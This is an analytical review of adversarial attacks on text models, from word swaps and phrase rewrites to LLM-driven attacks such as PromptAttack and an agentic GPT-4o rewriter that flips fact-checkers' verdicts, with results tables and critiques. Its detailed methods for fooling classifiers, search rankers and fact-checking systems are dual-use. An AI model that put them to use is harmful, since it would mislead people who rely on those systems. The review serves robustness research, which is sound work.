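In *Multi-granularity Textual Adversarial Attack with Behavior Cloning*, Chen, Su and Wei (2021) ran five word-level attacks against BERT on SST-2. PWWS is a greedy attack that takes synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database. The last column shows how much the number of grammar errors changed relative to the original texts.

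| Attack | Source of replacements | Success | Perplexity | Grammar errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic search | Embedding | 53.3% | 568 | +7.5% |
| TextFooler | Embedding | 85.4% | 782 | +8.9% |
| PWWS | WordNet | 75.1% | 838 | +8.4% |
| Particle swarm | HowNet | 85.6% | 759 | +5.0% |
| BERT-ATTACK | Masked language model | 90.4% | 687 | +15.3% |

BERT-ATTACK had the highest success rate but also added the most grammar errors, even though its replacement words are supposed to fit the context. On MNLI, an inference dataset, its texts had a perplexity of 11,762, compared with 2,657 for TextFooler. The results don't isolate the effect of where the replacement words come from, because the attacks also search differently. For example, the genetic attack and TextFooler both use embeddings, but their success rates differ by 32 percentage points.

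The ranking of the attacks isn't stable either. In the Charmer experiments, also with BERT on SST-2, TextFooler rose to 95.2% and BERT-ATTACK fell to 69.6%. The two studies used different trained copies of BERT and may have configured the attacks differently, and either difference could have reversed the ranking. In a fairer comparison, Chen and colleagues tried several sources of replacement words inside their own attack. They found that the masked language model worked best, but they give no figures.

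Readers may not notice a word swap, which makes a change of meaning harder to catch than a typo. Abad Rocamora and colleagues cite a 2023 study of TextGrad, a gradient-based attack on tokens, which found that 56.5% of its altered texts changed the sentence's meaning.

### Phrases

Unlike a word-swapping attack, CLARE (2021) can change the number of words in a text. It fills gaps with RoBERTa, a masked language model similar to BERT, and has three ways of making a gap. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) describes them as replace, insert and merge. Applied to the invented review "The acting is wonderful and I left smiling", they could work like this:

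| Operation | Where the gap goes | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Replace | In place of "wonderful" | The acting is remarkable and I left smiling |
| Insert | Before "wonderful" | The acting is quietly wonderful and I left smiling |
| Merge | In place of "left smiling" | The acting is wonderful and I smiled |

The attack searches for vulnerable places in the text and applies these operations one after another. An inserted word can change the meaning of a sentence while keeping it grammatical. For example, adding "rarely" to produce "The acting is rarely wonderful" leaves the sentence fluent but makes it negative, so a victim model that now labels the review negative is correct.

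CLARE still fills one gap with one token at a time. A larger rewrite, such as "does a superb job" for "is wonderful", needs a model that can write several words together. *Phrase-level Textual Adversarial Attack with Label Preservation* (2022) presents PLAT, which uses BART, an encoder-decoder, for this. PLAT finds the phrases that most affect the victim's score, has BART write several versions of each, and keeps the version that disturbs the victim's prediction most. To reduce changes of meaning, it filters the rewrites with masked language models that take the correct label into account. These models need plenty of labelled training text, so the filter may work less well on small datasets. The attack is also slow, taking about a minute per adversarial example against BERT.

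Rewriting a phrase can change word order and grammar as well as vocabulary, but it gives the attacker less control. The more words the model rewrites, the more likely it is to drop a detail.

### Combining levels: TextBugger and MAYA

The simplest multi-level attacks, such as TextBugger, try edits of different sizes on the same word and keep the most damaging one. For each important word, TextBugger can insert a space, delete a letter, swap two neighbouring letters, replace a letter with one that looks similar, or replace the whole word with a nearby one in an embedding. "Wonderful" could become "wonderfu1" in one text and "marvellous" in another, depending on how the victim model responds. TextBugger had a lower success rate than DeepWordBug in the Charmer tests, but this doesn't show that mixing levels is harmful, because TextBugger also rejects altered texts whose sentence-encoder similarity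 to the original is too low. Its average similarity was 0.91, compared with 0.80 for DeepWordBug.

Chen and colleagues combine words with much larger units in an attack called MAYA. They leave characters out, on the grounds that typos are ungrammatical and easy to defend against. MAYA repeats three steps:

1. **Generate.** A parser divides the sentence into its grammatical units. In "The plot is thin but the acting is wonderful throughout", these include "the acting", "is wonderful throughout", the two clauses and the whole sentence. Three paraphrase models, one of which translates the text into another language and back, rewrite each unit while the rest stays as it is. MAYA discards rewrites that add grammar errors and prefers those closest to the original in meaning. It also makes one version of the sentence for each word, with that word hidden.
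2. **Verify.** The attack submits all these versions to the victim. If any paraphrased version changes the label, it returns the one most similar to the original.
3. **Pick.** Otherwise, it takes the version that lowered the victim's confidence most. If that version has a hidden word, MAYA fills the gap with up to ten suggestions from BERT, leaving out antonyms listed in WordNet, and submits each one. If none succeeds, the most damaging sentence becomes the starting point for the next round.

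If the ten-word example had seven grammatical units and one rewrite for each, the first round would need 17 queries, seven to test the rewrites and ten to test the sentence with each word hidden. Filling a gap would take up to ten more. Hiding a word tests its importance before the attack uses queries on replacements. Because edits carry over between rounds, MAYA can change a word and then paraphrase the phrase around it.

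Against BERT on SST-2, MAYA succeeded on 98.8% of the texts with 71 queries, compared with 90.4% and 81 queries for BERT-ATTACK. MAYA's altered texts had an average perplexity of 415, lower than for any of the five word-level attacks. They also had 4.2% fewer grammar errors than the originals, probably because the paraphrase models corrected some of the reviewers' grammar. A version that used only back-translation succeeded on 97.8% of the texts, so the other two paraphrase models added little to the success rate.

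Chen and colleagues also asked three people to label each of 100 original and 100 altered sentences. The majority label was correct for 88% of the original sentences and 84% of the altered ones. Naturalness ratings, on a scale of 1 to 5, fell from 4.24 to 3.96.

### Training MAYA to use fewer queries

MAYA uses most of its queries to find out which candidate looks most promising. The second version of the attack, MAYAπ, predicts this with a model instead of querying the victim. The model, another BERT with one output, scores each candidate given the current sentence, and the attack follows the candidate with the highest score. If that candidate is a paraphrase, the attack needs only one query, but a hidden word still needs a query for each replacement.

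Training uses behaviour cloning, which means learning to copy an expert's choices. The expert here is the translation-only version of MAYA, attacking a local model with the same architecture as the real victim. If the candidates have scores s₁ to s_k and the expert chooses candidate c, the training loss is

−log(exp(s_c) / Σ exp(s_i))

The loss falls as the expert's choice gets a higher score than the others. A model trained only to copy the expert's attacks would have no examples to follow after its first mistake, since the expert would never have produced the resulting sentence. During training, MAYAπ therefore acts on its own predictions, and the expert labels the best choice for each sentence MAYAπ reaches. Chen and colleagues call the method reinforcement learning, although the update is ordinary classification with the expert's choices as labels.

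These are the results against BERT on three datasets:

| Dataset | MAYA: success | Queries | MAYAπ: success | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, film reviews | 98.8% | 71 | 94.4% | 18 |
| MNLI, inference | 91.7% | 76 | 85.4% | 27 |
| AG's News, news topics | 93.1% | 203 | 81.0% | 42 |

The trained version used 65 to 80% fewer queries, but its success rate was 4 to 12 percentage points lower. The query counts exclude those made to the local model during training. An untrained copy with random scores still succeeded on 74.2% of the SST-2 texts with 31 queries. Much of the attack's strength therefore comes from the candidates it can choose between. Training raises the success rate by about 20 percentage points and uses 13 fewer queries.

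The attacker doesn't need to know the victim's exact architecture. When the victim was RoBERTa, a MAYAπ trained against BERT succeeded on 94.9% of the texts, compared with 95.2% for one trained against RoBERTa. When the victim was a BiLSTM, a much older kind of network, the MAYAπ trained against BERT succeeded on 92.9%, compared with 98.0% for one trained against the BiLSTM.

With hard-label access, if no replacement succeeds, the attack continues from the sentence least similar to the original, because a larger change should be more likely to cause an error. It may also be more likely to change the meaning. This version succeeded against BERT on 94.9% of the SST-2 texts with 22 queries. In the same test, the hard-label genetic attack from 2020 succeeded on 81.8% with 7,461 queries.

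### One agent finds the positions, another assembles the edits

Liu, de Rijke and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-granular Adversarial Attacks against Black-box Neural Ranking Models*, attack models that rank documents by relevance to a search query. The attacker wants to raise a document in the results for a given query. Any rise counts as a success, which makes the goal more lenient than changing a classifier's label. The attacker sees only the order of the results, so the attack, RL-MARA, trains a substitute model to imitate the ranking and works on the substitute.

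RL-MARA can change single words, phrases of two to five words, and sentence-level spans of six to ten words, up to 25 words in total. Its first agent computes the substitute model's gradient at each word of the document and scores each position for a word change, a phrase change, a sentence change and no change. Existing attacks then prepare an edit for each chosen position. One swaps synonyms, a version of PLAT rewrites phrases, and a third replaces sentences with text optimised to mislead the ranking. The second agent picks from these edits one at a time until it reaches the 25-word limit.

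Reinforcement learning trains both agents together. An edit that lowers the document's relevance score earns a reward of −1. Otherwise, the reward is

r = (rise in relevance) / (words changed) + 0.2 × (similarity + fluency)

ChatGPT supplies the last two scores, each between 0 and 1. Dividing the increase in relevance by the number of words changed stops the agents from always choosing the largest edits. If a one-word change raises the relevance by 0.5, a ten-word change has to raise it by 5 to give the same first term.

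RankLLM, a smaller model trained to copy ChatGPT's rankings, was the hardest model to attack in the tests. For each query, RL-MARA tried to promote the five lowest of the top 100 documents. It raised 95.6% of them, by 85 places on average. Stuffing the documents with words from the query raised 89.8%, but five annotators judged only 6% of the stuffed documents to be unaltered, compared with 87% of RL-MARA's and 90% of the originals. The sample was small, with 32 documents per attack. Without the similarity and fluency reward, the share of RL-MARA's documents judged unaltered fell to 58%.

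### Does mixing levels help by itself?

MAYA and RL-MARA both do better than attacks on a single level, but they also introduce new search methods, so the headline results can't show how much the mixture contributes. Both papers include ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system at a time. Chen and colleagues restricted the kinds of unit that MAYA could change in SST-2 texts, again with BERT as the victim:

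| Units that MAYA may change | Success | Queries | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clauses only | 12.9% | 6 | 316 |
| Noun phrases only | 12.9% | 13 | 298 |
| Verb phrases only | 15.8% | 9 | 357 |
| Adjectives only | 43.6% | 23 | 363 |
| All phrases, no single words | 51.9% | 26 | 382 |
| Everything | 98.8% | 71 | 415 |

Letting the attack change single words as well as phrases nearly doubled its success rate. Changing only adjectives succeeded more than three times as often as changing only clauses, which makes sense for film reviews, where one adjective often conveys the reviewer's opinion. Larger rewrites were more fluent but fooled the victim model less often.

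It is harder to tell whether attacking phrases as well as words adds much. For the words-only condition, Chen and colleagues used BERT-ATTACK, which scored 90.4%, instead of MAYA restricted to words. The two attacks search differently and apply different filters, so we can't attribute the whole 8.4-point gap to phrases.

RL-MARA's variants come closer to a fair test, because they share the same victim, component attacks, first agent and limit of 25 words. These are the results for the low-ranked documents against RankLLM on MS MARCO, a web search dataset:

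| Variant | Documents raised | Average rise | Reached the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| One level per document | 83.8% | 62.6 places | 21.2% |
| All three levels in every document | 89.0% | 71.8 places | 27.0% |
| Highest-scoring positions, any mixture | 89.7% | 74.8 places | 28.9% |
| Full attack, with the second agent | 95.6% | 85.0 places | 34.3% |

Allowing any mixture of levels added 12.2 places to the average rise, and the second agent added another 10.2 by choosing the edits better. By this measure, mixing levels accounted for a little over half of the improvement. The comparison may overstate the benefit of mixing, because the first variant discards every position that the first agent marked for another level and so may run out of positions before it has used its 25 words.

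The two studies got different results for large edits. In the ranking tests, the sentence-level attacks beat the word-level and phrase-level ones, but clauses were among MAYA's weakest units. The operations are very different, though, because MAYA's paraphrase has to keep the clause's meaning, while a sentence-level ranking attack can add new material that makes the document look relevant to the query.

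Neither ablation includes character edits. Liu and colleagues exclude them for the same reasons as Chen and colleagues, but Charmer's results make those reasons look weaker than they did in 2021. A useful experiment would add Charmer's edits to a word and phrase attack while keeping the victim model, constraints and number of queries fixed.

### Scripts with other units

Character, word and phrase are convenient levels for English, but other scripts divide text differently. Tibetan combines 30 consonant letters and four vowel letters into syllables and separates the syllables with a mark called a tsheg. A Tibetan word has one or more syllables, so the syllable is a level between character and word. Existing attacks on Chinese text swap characters for others that sound alike or replace them with pinyin, the Latin spelling of their sounds.

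Cao, Dawa and colleagues (2024), in *Pay Attention to the Robustness of Chinese Minority Language Models!*, built a Tibetan attack called TSAttacker that replaces whole syllables. It draws on embeddings of 7,652 syllables and allows a replacement if the angle between the two embeddings is at most 45 degrees. For each syllable, the attack finds the replacement that lowers the probability of the correct label most, and calls this drop ΔP. It also measures the drop S when an "unknown" marker takes the syllable's place. It then makes the replacements in order of

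softmax(S) × ΔP

where the softmax turns the values of S for all the syllables into positive weights that add up to 1. PWWS uses the same formula for English words. A syllable comes early in the order if it matters to the victim and also has a damaging replacement.

TSAttacker targeted two sizes of CINO, a language model for Chinese minority languages. On news titles averaging 16 syllables, it reported success rates of 76.1% for the smaller model and 74.9% for the larger, with fewer than two syllables changed on average. The rates were 71.2% and 67.0% on full news documents, and 63.8% and 65.7% on short texts labelled by sentiment.

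These rates appear to include texts that the victim had already misclassified. The algorithm counts any change of label as a success, even from the wrong label to the right one. In the sentiment test, the smaller model's accuracy fell only from 74.3% to 51.9%. If the 63.8% refers to all 1,000 test texts, the attack changed 638 labels. Based on the fall in accuracy, about 431 of these went from right to wrong and 207 from wrong to right. The success rate on correctly classified texts would then be 431 out of 743, or 58%.

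Cao and colleagues judge the quality of the altered texts by how many syllables changed, but that count can't show whether a Tibetan reader would still give the texts their original label. Replacing one syllable of a longer word can produce a different word or no word at all, even when the replacement is close to the original in the embedding.

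## How can a model write the whole altered sentence?

The paraphrase models in MAYA mostly rewrite one grammatical unit at a time and leave the rest of the sentence alone. A model can also rewrite the whole text in one go. In the simplest attacks of this kind, the attacker never trains the model against the victim. The model writes several candidates, and the attack succeeds if the victim mislabels at least one that passes the filters. The victim's answers only decide which candidate the attacker keeps. (Other attacks also use those answers to train the writer.)

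### Back-translation and SCPN

Back-translation translates a sentence into another language and back. The result rarely has exactly the same wording as the original, and a translation system can supply several candidates by listing its most probable outputs. Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks*, translated English into Czech and back, keeping ten candidates per sentence. The results stayed close to the originals. Most changes were word swaps, such as "weakness" for "frailty", and 28.7% of the paraphrases had the same broad grammatical structure as their source. A search setting that forced more variety preserved meaning less well, and crowd workers said that 49% of its outputs were not paraphrases at all.

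Iyyer and colleagues built SCPN to change a sentence's structure on purpose. It is an encoder-decoder that takes a sentence and a target structure. The target structure comes from a parse, the tree that shows how words group into phrases and clauses. "She drove home" is a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase, so the top two levels of its parse are S → NP VP. Iyyer and colleagues call these top two levels a template.

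Back-translation also supplied the training data, over 50 million pairs of sentences. A parser labelled the structure of the back-translated sentence in each pair, and SCPN learned to produce that sentence from the original and the parse. At step t, the decoder computes

h_t = LSTM(w_{t−1}, a_t, p_t)

Here w_{t−1} is the previous word, a_t is a weighted average of the encoder's vectors for the original sentence, and p_t is the same kind of average for the target parse. The weights change at every step, so the decoder can give more weight to the part of the parse it is currently filling. It can also copy words from the original sentence.

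When Iyyer and colleagues gave SCPN only a template, it often lost the meaning and wrote short, formulaic sentences, so they trained another network to expand the template into a full parse first. For each text, the attack draws ten templates at random from the twenty most common and writes one paraphrase from each. One paraphrase changed "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" to "in watching the child suffer, there is no pleasure", and the victim model no longer classified the review as negative.

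At least one SCPN paraphrase fooled the victim, a bidirectional LSTM, on 41.8% of held-out film-review sentences, compared with 20.2% for back-translation. On SICK, an inference dataset of short, simple sentences, the figures were 33.8% and 20.4%. These appear to be shares of all held-out texts, including those the victim already misclassified, so the attack success rates would be somewhat higher. Crowd workers gave the original label to SCPN's paraphrases of film reviews more often than to the back-translated ones, so SCPN's higher rate on reviews doesn't come from a greater loss of meaning.

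Either attack needs at most ten queries per text, plus one to check the original. However, the attacker learns nothing from a failed candidate, because it picks templates at random or tries translations in a fixed order. Some templates also don't fit the sentence. SCPN turned "with the help of captain picard, the borg will be prepared for everything" into "oh, come on captain picard, the borg line for everything", because the template required an interjection.

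### Changing the style

*Mind the Style of Text!* (Qi and colleagues, 2021) introduced an attack that rewrites a text in a different style. According to *A Survey of Text Style Transfer* (2024), the reasoning is that style is irrelevant to many classification tasks, so an attacker can change it without changing the correct label. A film review, for example, can keep its verdict when it is rewritten in the language of a tweet or of the Bible. The attack uses STRAP, a style-transfer model built on paraphrasing. One model paraphrases the text in plain wording, which removes most of its style, and another, trained on texts in the target style, rewrites the result in that style. The attacker can try several styles and keep a version that the victim model mislabels.

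In *Finding a Needle in the Adversarial Haystack*, Kassem and Saad (2024) compared this style-transfer attack, using five styles, with SCPN on five victim models, from BERT to the newer DeBERTa-v3. The victims correctly classified only 28 to 37% of the style-transferred texts, compared with 69 to 96% of SCPN's. Their accuracy was 63 to 90% on texts from an ordinary paraphrase model that had not been trained against the victim.

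Style transfer looks much stronger by this measure, but the accuracy figures assume that each text still has its original label. In a small check on film reviews, annotators found the original sentiment in only 10 of 31 style-transferred texts and 17 of 33 SCPN texts, so many of the victim models' apparent errors may have been correct answers. *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* (2022) suggests that attacks that use style transfer to plant a weakness in the victim's training data may have the same problem.

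### Searching between sentences

In *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017) represent each sentence as a point in a continuous space, because text itself can't be changed in small steps. They move the point slightly and have a model write the sentence that corresponds to the new position.

Their system uses a generative adversarial network, a pair of networks that train against each other. The generator G turns random numbers into data, while a critic learns to tell its output from real data. For text, G produces a numerical code, which a decoder turns into words. A further network, the inverter I, does the reverse and finds the point that corresponds to an existing sentence. Zhao and colleagues trained the system on SNLI sentences, without using the victim, and represented each sentence by 100 numbers. If G also includes the decoding step, the attack looks for

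z* = argmin ‖z − I(x)‖ subject to f(G(z)) ≠ f(x)

In words, it wants the point nearest to the original whose sentence gets a different label from the victim. The condition uses the victim's own answer, f(x), instead of the correct label y, so the attack can run on unlabelled text. The simpler of its two search methods works like this:

1. Use the inverter to find the point for the original sentence.
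2. Sample 100 points close to it, decode each into a sentence, and submit the sentences to the victim.
3. If any sentence changes the label, return the one whose point is closest to the original's. Otherwise, widen the range by 0.01 and sample again.

Zhao and colleagues attacked three inference classifiers with accuracies of 62%, 70% and 89%. The average distance to the chosen point was 0.12, 0.14 and 0.26, respectively. With steps of 0.01 and 100 samples per step, these distances suggest roughly 1,200 queries for the least accurate classifier and 2,600 for the most accurate. A version of the attack that starts with a wide range and then narrows it was about four times as fast.

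The attack is therefore search-based, even though a model writes every word of its output. The generator and the inverter are reused for each new text, but they contain no information about the victim, so the search for a weakness starts again with each sentence, as it does in TextFooler.

Nearby points don't always produce sentences with the same meaning. In one test, the premise described a man grilling, and the second sentence was "The man is walking his dog". The attack changed the second sentence to "The man is walking by the dog" against the weakest classifier and to "A man is winning a race" against the strongest. A man who is grilling is presumably not winning a race, so the correct label may still be "contradiction", but the new sentence is not a paraphrase. The search range grows until the classifier's label changes, so sentences generated against stronger classifiers tend to be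 less faithful to the original.

### PromptAttack

A large language model can replace all these specialised models, because an attacker can ask it in plain English for a typo, a synonym or a new sentence structure. In *An LLM can Fool Itself*, Xu, Kong and colleagues (2023) had the model under attack write its own adversarial examples. Their attack, PromptAttack, gives the model a text with its correct label and asks it to make one kind of change that keeps the meaning but would get the text another label. There are nine kinds of change, three each at the character, word and sentence levels.

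A filter then checks that each result reaches a minimum BERTScore. It also limits character-level and word-level versions to changing at most 15% of the words, but sets no such limit for sentence-level versions. The full attack tries all nine kinds of change and, if more than one fools the victim model, returns the version with the highest BERTScore. Optionally, the attack also gives the model that writes the changes five examples of the requested change.

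Xu and colleagues attacked GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2, all from 2023 or earlier. They tested the models on film reviews (SST-2), pairs of possibly duplicate questions (QQP), and three inference datasets, one of which has two test sets. The table gives success rates against GPT-3.5 with the five examples. The last column averages the five test sets other than SST-2.

| Level | Requested change | SST-2 | Other test sets |
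|---|---|---|---|
| Character | Put typos in words | 3.1% | 11.4% |
| Character | Change letters | 18.9% | 16.1% |
| Character | Add characters at the end | 5.5% | 11.3% |
| Word | Swap in synonyms | 6.4% | 6.8% |
| Word | Delete unimportant words | 6.2% | 8.9% |
| Word | Add neutral words | 33.7% | 9.3% |
| Sentence | Add a meaningless handle | 25.8% | 13.1% |
| Sentence | Paraphrase | 39.2% | 10.1% |
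| Sentence | Change the syntax | 48.9% | 10.6% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that sentence-level changes are the strongest, but this result depends on the film reviews. On each of the other five test sets, changing a letter or two worked better than any sentence-level change, even though the sentence-level changes had no limit on the share of words they could change.

Trying all nine kinds of change raised the success rate on GPT-3.5 to 48.3% on average and 75.2% on film reviews. Without the five examples, the average was 42.5% on GPT-3.5, 50.8% on the smaller Llama 2 and 63.2% on the larger one. The examples made the smaller Llama 2 worse at attacking because it copied their format and joined two sentences with an arrow.

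The baseline was AdvGLUE, a fixed collection of adversarial texts made for BERT-type models, which fooled GPT-3.5 on 25.5% of its items. The comparison favours PromptAttack, which had nine attempts per text and could test each one on the target model. PromptAttack texts generated with GPT-3.5 also fooled the smaller Llama 2 model in 64.9% of cases and the larger one in 73.8%, both higher rates than against GPT-3.5 itself.

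Xu and colleagues say that the attack needs only a few queries but don't count them. The design implies up to nine queries to test the rewritten texts, plus one for the original. The attacker must also ask the victim to write the nine versions, which nearly doubles the total number of requests.

### Adding a sentence without rewriting the text

The handle in the table is a short random name, such as "@kjdjq2". Adding it after a review that called a film "kind of heartwarming, nonetheless" changed GPT-3.5's answer from positive to negative. PromptAttack has a language model repeat the review with the handle attached, but a one-line program could produce the same text. Xu and colleagues took the idea from CheckList, a 2020 testing method that adds random handles and web addresses to existing sentences.

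Jia and Liang used a more elaborate version of this idea in their 2017 attack on reading comprehension systems, which answer questions about a passage. They added a distracting sentence to the passage and left the rest unchanged. Suppose a passage says "Anna Berg designed the bridge in 1931", and the question is "Who designed the bridge?" An attacker could add "Carl Lund designed the tower in 1954". The correct answer is still Anna Berg, but a system that relies on matching words may answer "Carl Lund".

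Jia and Liang's attack adds a whole sentence but doesn't generate it end to end. According to Zhao and colleagues, the method relied on predefined rules and candidate words, and needed manual intervention. Adding a sentence keeps all the original words, so it can't lose a clause or a name as a paraphrase can. However, the new sentence must not change the correct answer, as "Anna Berg had no part in designing the bridge" would.

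### An agentic rewriter with ten queries

PromptAttack asks for a fixed set of changes and doesn't adjust them when they fail. *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (Bethany, Choo and colleagues, April 2026) presents an attack that adjusts its instructions between attempts. It uses GPT-4o in two roles, or "agents". One agent rewrites the text, and the other uses the results to revise the instructions for the next attempt. The attack has hard-label access and can make up to ten queries per text.

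Bethany and colleagues attacked four fact-checking systems, which look up evidence for a claim and then judge it true or false. They used 500 political claims with known verdicts. A rewrite counted as a success only if it changed the system's verdict and passed four checks: two similarity scores, a GPT-4o judgement that the central assertion was the same, and a smaller model's test of grammar and readability.

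The table shows the share of claims on which each attack succeeded. In the middle column, the attack runs without the agent that revises the instructions, so it makes up to ten separate attempts. The last column gives the best result from four older attacks that edit words or characters.

| Victim | Both agents | Rewriter alone | Best older attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifact (Google search, GPT-4o-mini) | 40.3% | 35.9% | 2.2% |
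| ICL (Google search, Qwen2-VL-72B) | 30.4% | 20.1% | 3.9% |
| Perplexity's Sonar (live web search) | 20.0% | 14.6% | 1.2% |
| ClaimBuster (an older system that matches words) | 97.0% | 95.0% | 26.6% |

Most of the success comes from a capable model's repeated attempts. Revising the instructions adds 4 to 10 percentage points on the three newer systems. The ClaimBuster figure overstates the damage because Bethany and colleagues counted "not enough information" as a wrong verdict. A system that matches words will often fail to find a reworded claim, which is much less serious than labeling a false claim true.

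The older attacks were at a serious disadvantage. They need class probabilities, which the fact-checkers don't provide, so they attacked a substitute RoBERTa classifier and the results were then tested on the real systems. They also had only ten queries each, while TextFooler uses one query per word just to rank the words. Bethany and colleagues acknowledge the unequal access but argue that the rewriter-only results show a real advantage for rewriting. That doesn't follow, since the rewriter still had up to ten attempts on the real system and the older attacks had none. A fairer comparison would give a hard-label word-swapping attack the same ten queries to the fact-checkers.

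The count of ten also leaves out the calls to GPT-4o that write, check and plan the attempts. They cost about $0.30 to $0.50 per claim, and each claim took 45 to 90 seconds. The attack reached 60 to 75% of its final success within four attempts, so stopping there would save money and keep most of the successes.

The successful rewrites were 28 to 54% longer than the original claims and harder to read. They also contained more hedging words, such as "might", "reportedly" and "potentially". Some of these words can change whether a claim is true. "The senator took bribes" may be false while "the senator reportedly took bribes" is true, and a fact-checker should then change its verdict. The GPT-4o check should reject such rewrites, but people have not checked the successful ones to see how reliably it does.

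### Gains and losses

An attack that writes the whole text can make several dependent changes at once, which is its main advantage. A paraphrase model can turn "The acting impressed everyone" into "Everyone admired the acting", which word-by-word swaps can't do. It can also change the tone, split a sentence, or move a clause to the front, and the result may be very fluent. The successful rewrites of the political claims were more predictable to a language model than the originals, with an average perplexity of 73 to 111 compared with 207.

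A generator can also supply many candidates cheaply, although they help less than their number suggests. If the nine kinds of change in PromptAttack had fooled GPT-3.5 independently of one another, the success rates in the table would combine to about 90% on film reviews:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₉) ≈ 0.90

The actual figure was 75%. The different changes often succeeded on the same reviews, presumably because GPT-3.5 was already close to changing its answer on those.

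In return, the attacker gives up control over the size of the change. Charmer fooled BERT on short film reviews with one or two character edits on average, while the successful GPT-4o rewrites differed by 70 to 86 edits from claims that averaged 103 characters. Explicit instructions help only partly. When SCPN worked from a template, only 51.6% of its paraphrases had the requested structure. It also dropped "moody, heartbreaking" from the start of one review, and a sentiment classifier might well need those words.

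Names and numbers are at particular risk when a model writes the whole sentence. An editing attack can protect them with a rule that forbids changes to those words, but a generator has to reproduce them every time. Kassem and Saad trained a paraphraser with a reward for keeping the meaning, but it still turned the film title "the bourne identity" into "the identity of bourne". Similarity scores can miss such errors. Kassem and Saad note that BERTScore rates "I bought an iPad" and "I bought a Laptop" as highly similar, and a rewrite that changes "fell from 8% to 6%" to "fell from 6% to 8%" contains exactly the same words as the original. An attacker could also check that each name and number in the original appears in the rewrite, but this check would miss the swapped percentages.

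## How can an attack learn from many texts and still make small edits?

A model that rewrites a whole sentence may drop a name or a clause. An attack that keeps most of the original words is less likely to do this, and it can still learn from the texts it has already attacked. It can learn which words to replace, which replacements to try, or a few extra words that cause errors when added to almost any text. The trained version of MAYA, for instance, learns by copying the choices of a slower search, while other attacks learn directly from the victim model's outputs.

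### Learning which words to replace

Reinforcement learning treats an attack as a series of steps, each with a state, an action and a reward. Zang and colleagues apply this to word swaps. The state is in effect the sentence with the replacements made so far, and an action picks a word and one of its candidate replacements. The reward for step t is the fall in the victim's probability for the correct label y:

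r_t = P(y|x) − P(y|x_t)

Here x is the original sentence and x_t is the version after t replacements. The policy consists of the chance of picking each word and the chance of picking each candidate for that word. With soft-label access, the attack works like this:

1. Give every word the same chance, and every candidate for a given word the same chance.
2. Draw up to a quarter of the words, and one replacement for each.
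3. Make the replacements one at a time, submitting the sentence after each. Stop if the label changes.
4. Otherwise, make the choices that led to high rewards more likely, and go back to step 2 with the original sentence.

Each choice also gets part of the credit for later rewards:

G_t = r_t + 0.4 r_{t+1} + 0.16 r_{t+2} + …

Suppose the attack makes three replacements in a 12-word review, and the probability of "positive" falls from 0.94 to 0.90, then 0.70, then 0.64. The rewards are 0.04, 0.24 and 0.30, and the credits are about 0.18, 0.36 and 0.30. The second replacement caused most of the drop and gets the most credit. The third gets almost as much, although it lowered the probability by only 0.06, because the formula measures every reward from the original sentence. Over many draws, the same replacement will come at different points in the sequence, which should average out the effect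 of its position.

The soft-label attack discards these probabilities after each sentence, while the hard-label version keeps its policy from one sentence to the next. A small network on top of a frozen copy of BERT takes in any sentence and predicts which words are worth replacing. All sentences also share one set of replacement probabilities for each word in the vocabulary. If "wondrous" has often worked as a replacement for "wonderful", the attack is more likely to try it early when attacking the next review.

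A victim that returns only labels can't provide the rewards needed to train this policy, so Zang and colleagues first trained the policy on a stand-in BERT classifier whose probabilities they could see. The attack then starts from the trained policy and keeps adjusting it to the real victim. Each replacement that fails to change the label gets a reward of −1, which makes that choice less likely in the next round.

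The table shows the average number of queries per text in the hard-label tests, with a limit of 1,000. In each pair of columns, the two attacks use the same source of replacement words.

| Victim and task | Genetic search | Trained policy | Particle swarm | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT, film reviews | 299 | 70 | 159 | 51 |
| XLNet, news topics | 557 | 55 | 117 | 57 |
| RoBERTa, inference | 163 | 50 | 66 | 28 |

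The trained policy also had higher success rates, and human judges found its altered texts about as valid as those of the other attacks. It used more queries than genetic search only on a commercial sentiment service (34 versus 29).

It is unclear how much of this comes from learning across texts. Zang and colleagues say that their hard-label attack would perform poorly without the trained starting point, but their main results don't test this. The trained policy used fewer queries than their soft-label attack in five of six comparisons, even though it saw only labels. But genetic search and particle swarm, which have no training, also used fewer queries in the hard-label tests than in the soft-label tests, in all six comparisons, so something other than training may have lowered the counts. Zang and colleagues also tried a trained starting point for the soft-label attack and found the gain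 marginal compared with the extra time. Their results are stronger evidence for adapting to the current sentence than for learning from earlier ones.

### Learning which replacements to try

RL-ATTACK keeps the usual search but trains the model that suggests replacement words. Chen and colleagues start with BERT, a masked language model that suggests words to fit a gap, and train it to suggest words that also mislead a particular victim model.

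BERT turns each position in the text into a list of 768 numbers, and its last layers turn that list into a probability for each of 30,522 tokens. The attack leaves almost all of the model unchanged. It trains only a 768-by-768 transformation near the end, which has about 590,000 parameters, and one adjustable number for each token. Together they make up about 0.6 million of the model's 109.5 million parameters. Training repeats four steps:

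1. Take a text from the training set and hide three random tokens.
2. Draw a replacement for each from the model's current probabilities.
3. Submit the altered text to the victim. The reward r is the fall in the probability of the correct label.
4. Change the trainable parameters in the direction r · Σ ∇log A(t_j|x), where A(t_j|x) is the probability that the attacker gave to the replacement at position j.

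All three replacements get the same reward, so a harmless word gains probability if it appears alongside a damaging one. With enough texts, these accidents should largely cancel out. Because the positions are random, the model learns to find damaging words anywhere in a sentence. Training needs only soft-label access to the victim.

On a new text, RL-ATTACK deletes each token in turn, as TextFooler does with words, to find the three that most affect the victim model's prediction. For each of the three, it greedily tries the trained model's 40 most probable replacements, keeping those that most lower the probability of the correct label. Of the four components of an editing attack, only the transformation, which proposes the replacements, is learned.

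Chen and colleagues tested this by attacking BERT classifiers trained for natural language inference. During training, the attack could change both sentences of a pair, but in the tests it could change only the second, the hypothesis. The table compares the trained attack with its untrained version and with two older soft-label attacks. "Accuracy" means the classifier's accuracy after the attack, so lower is better for the attacker.

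| Attack | SNLI: accuracy | Queries | MNLI matched: accuracy | Queries | MNLI mismatched: accuracy | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
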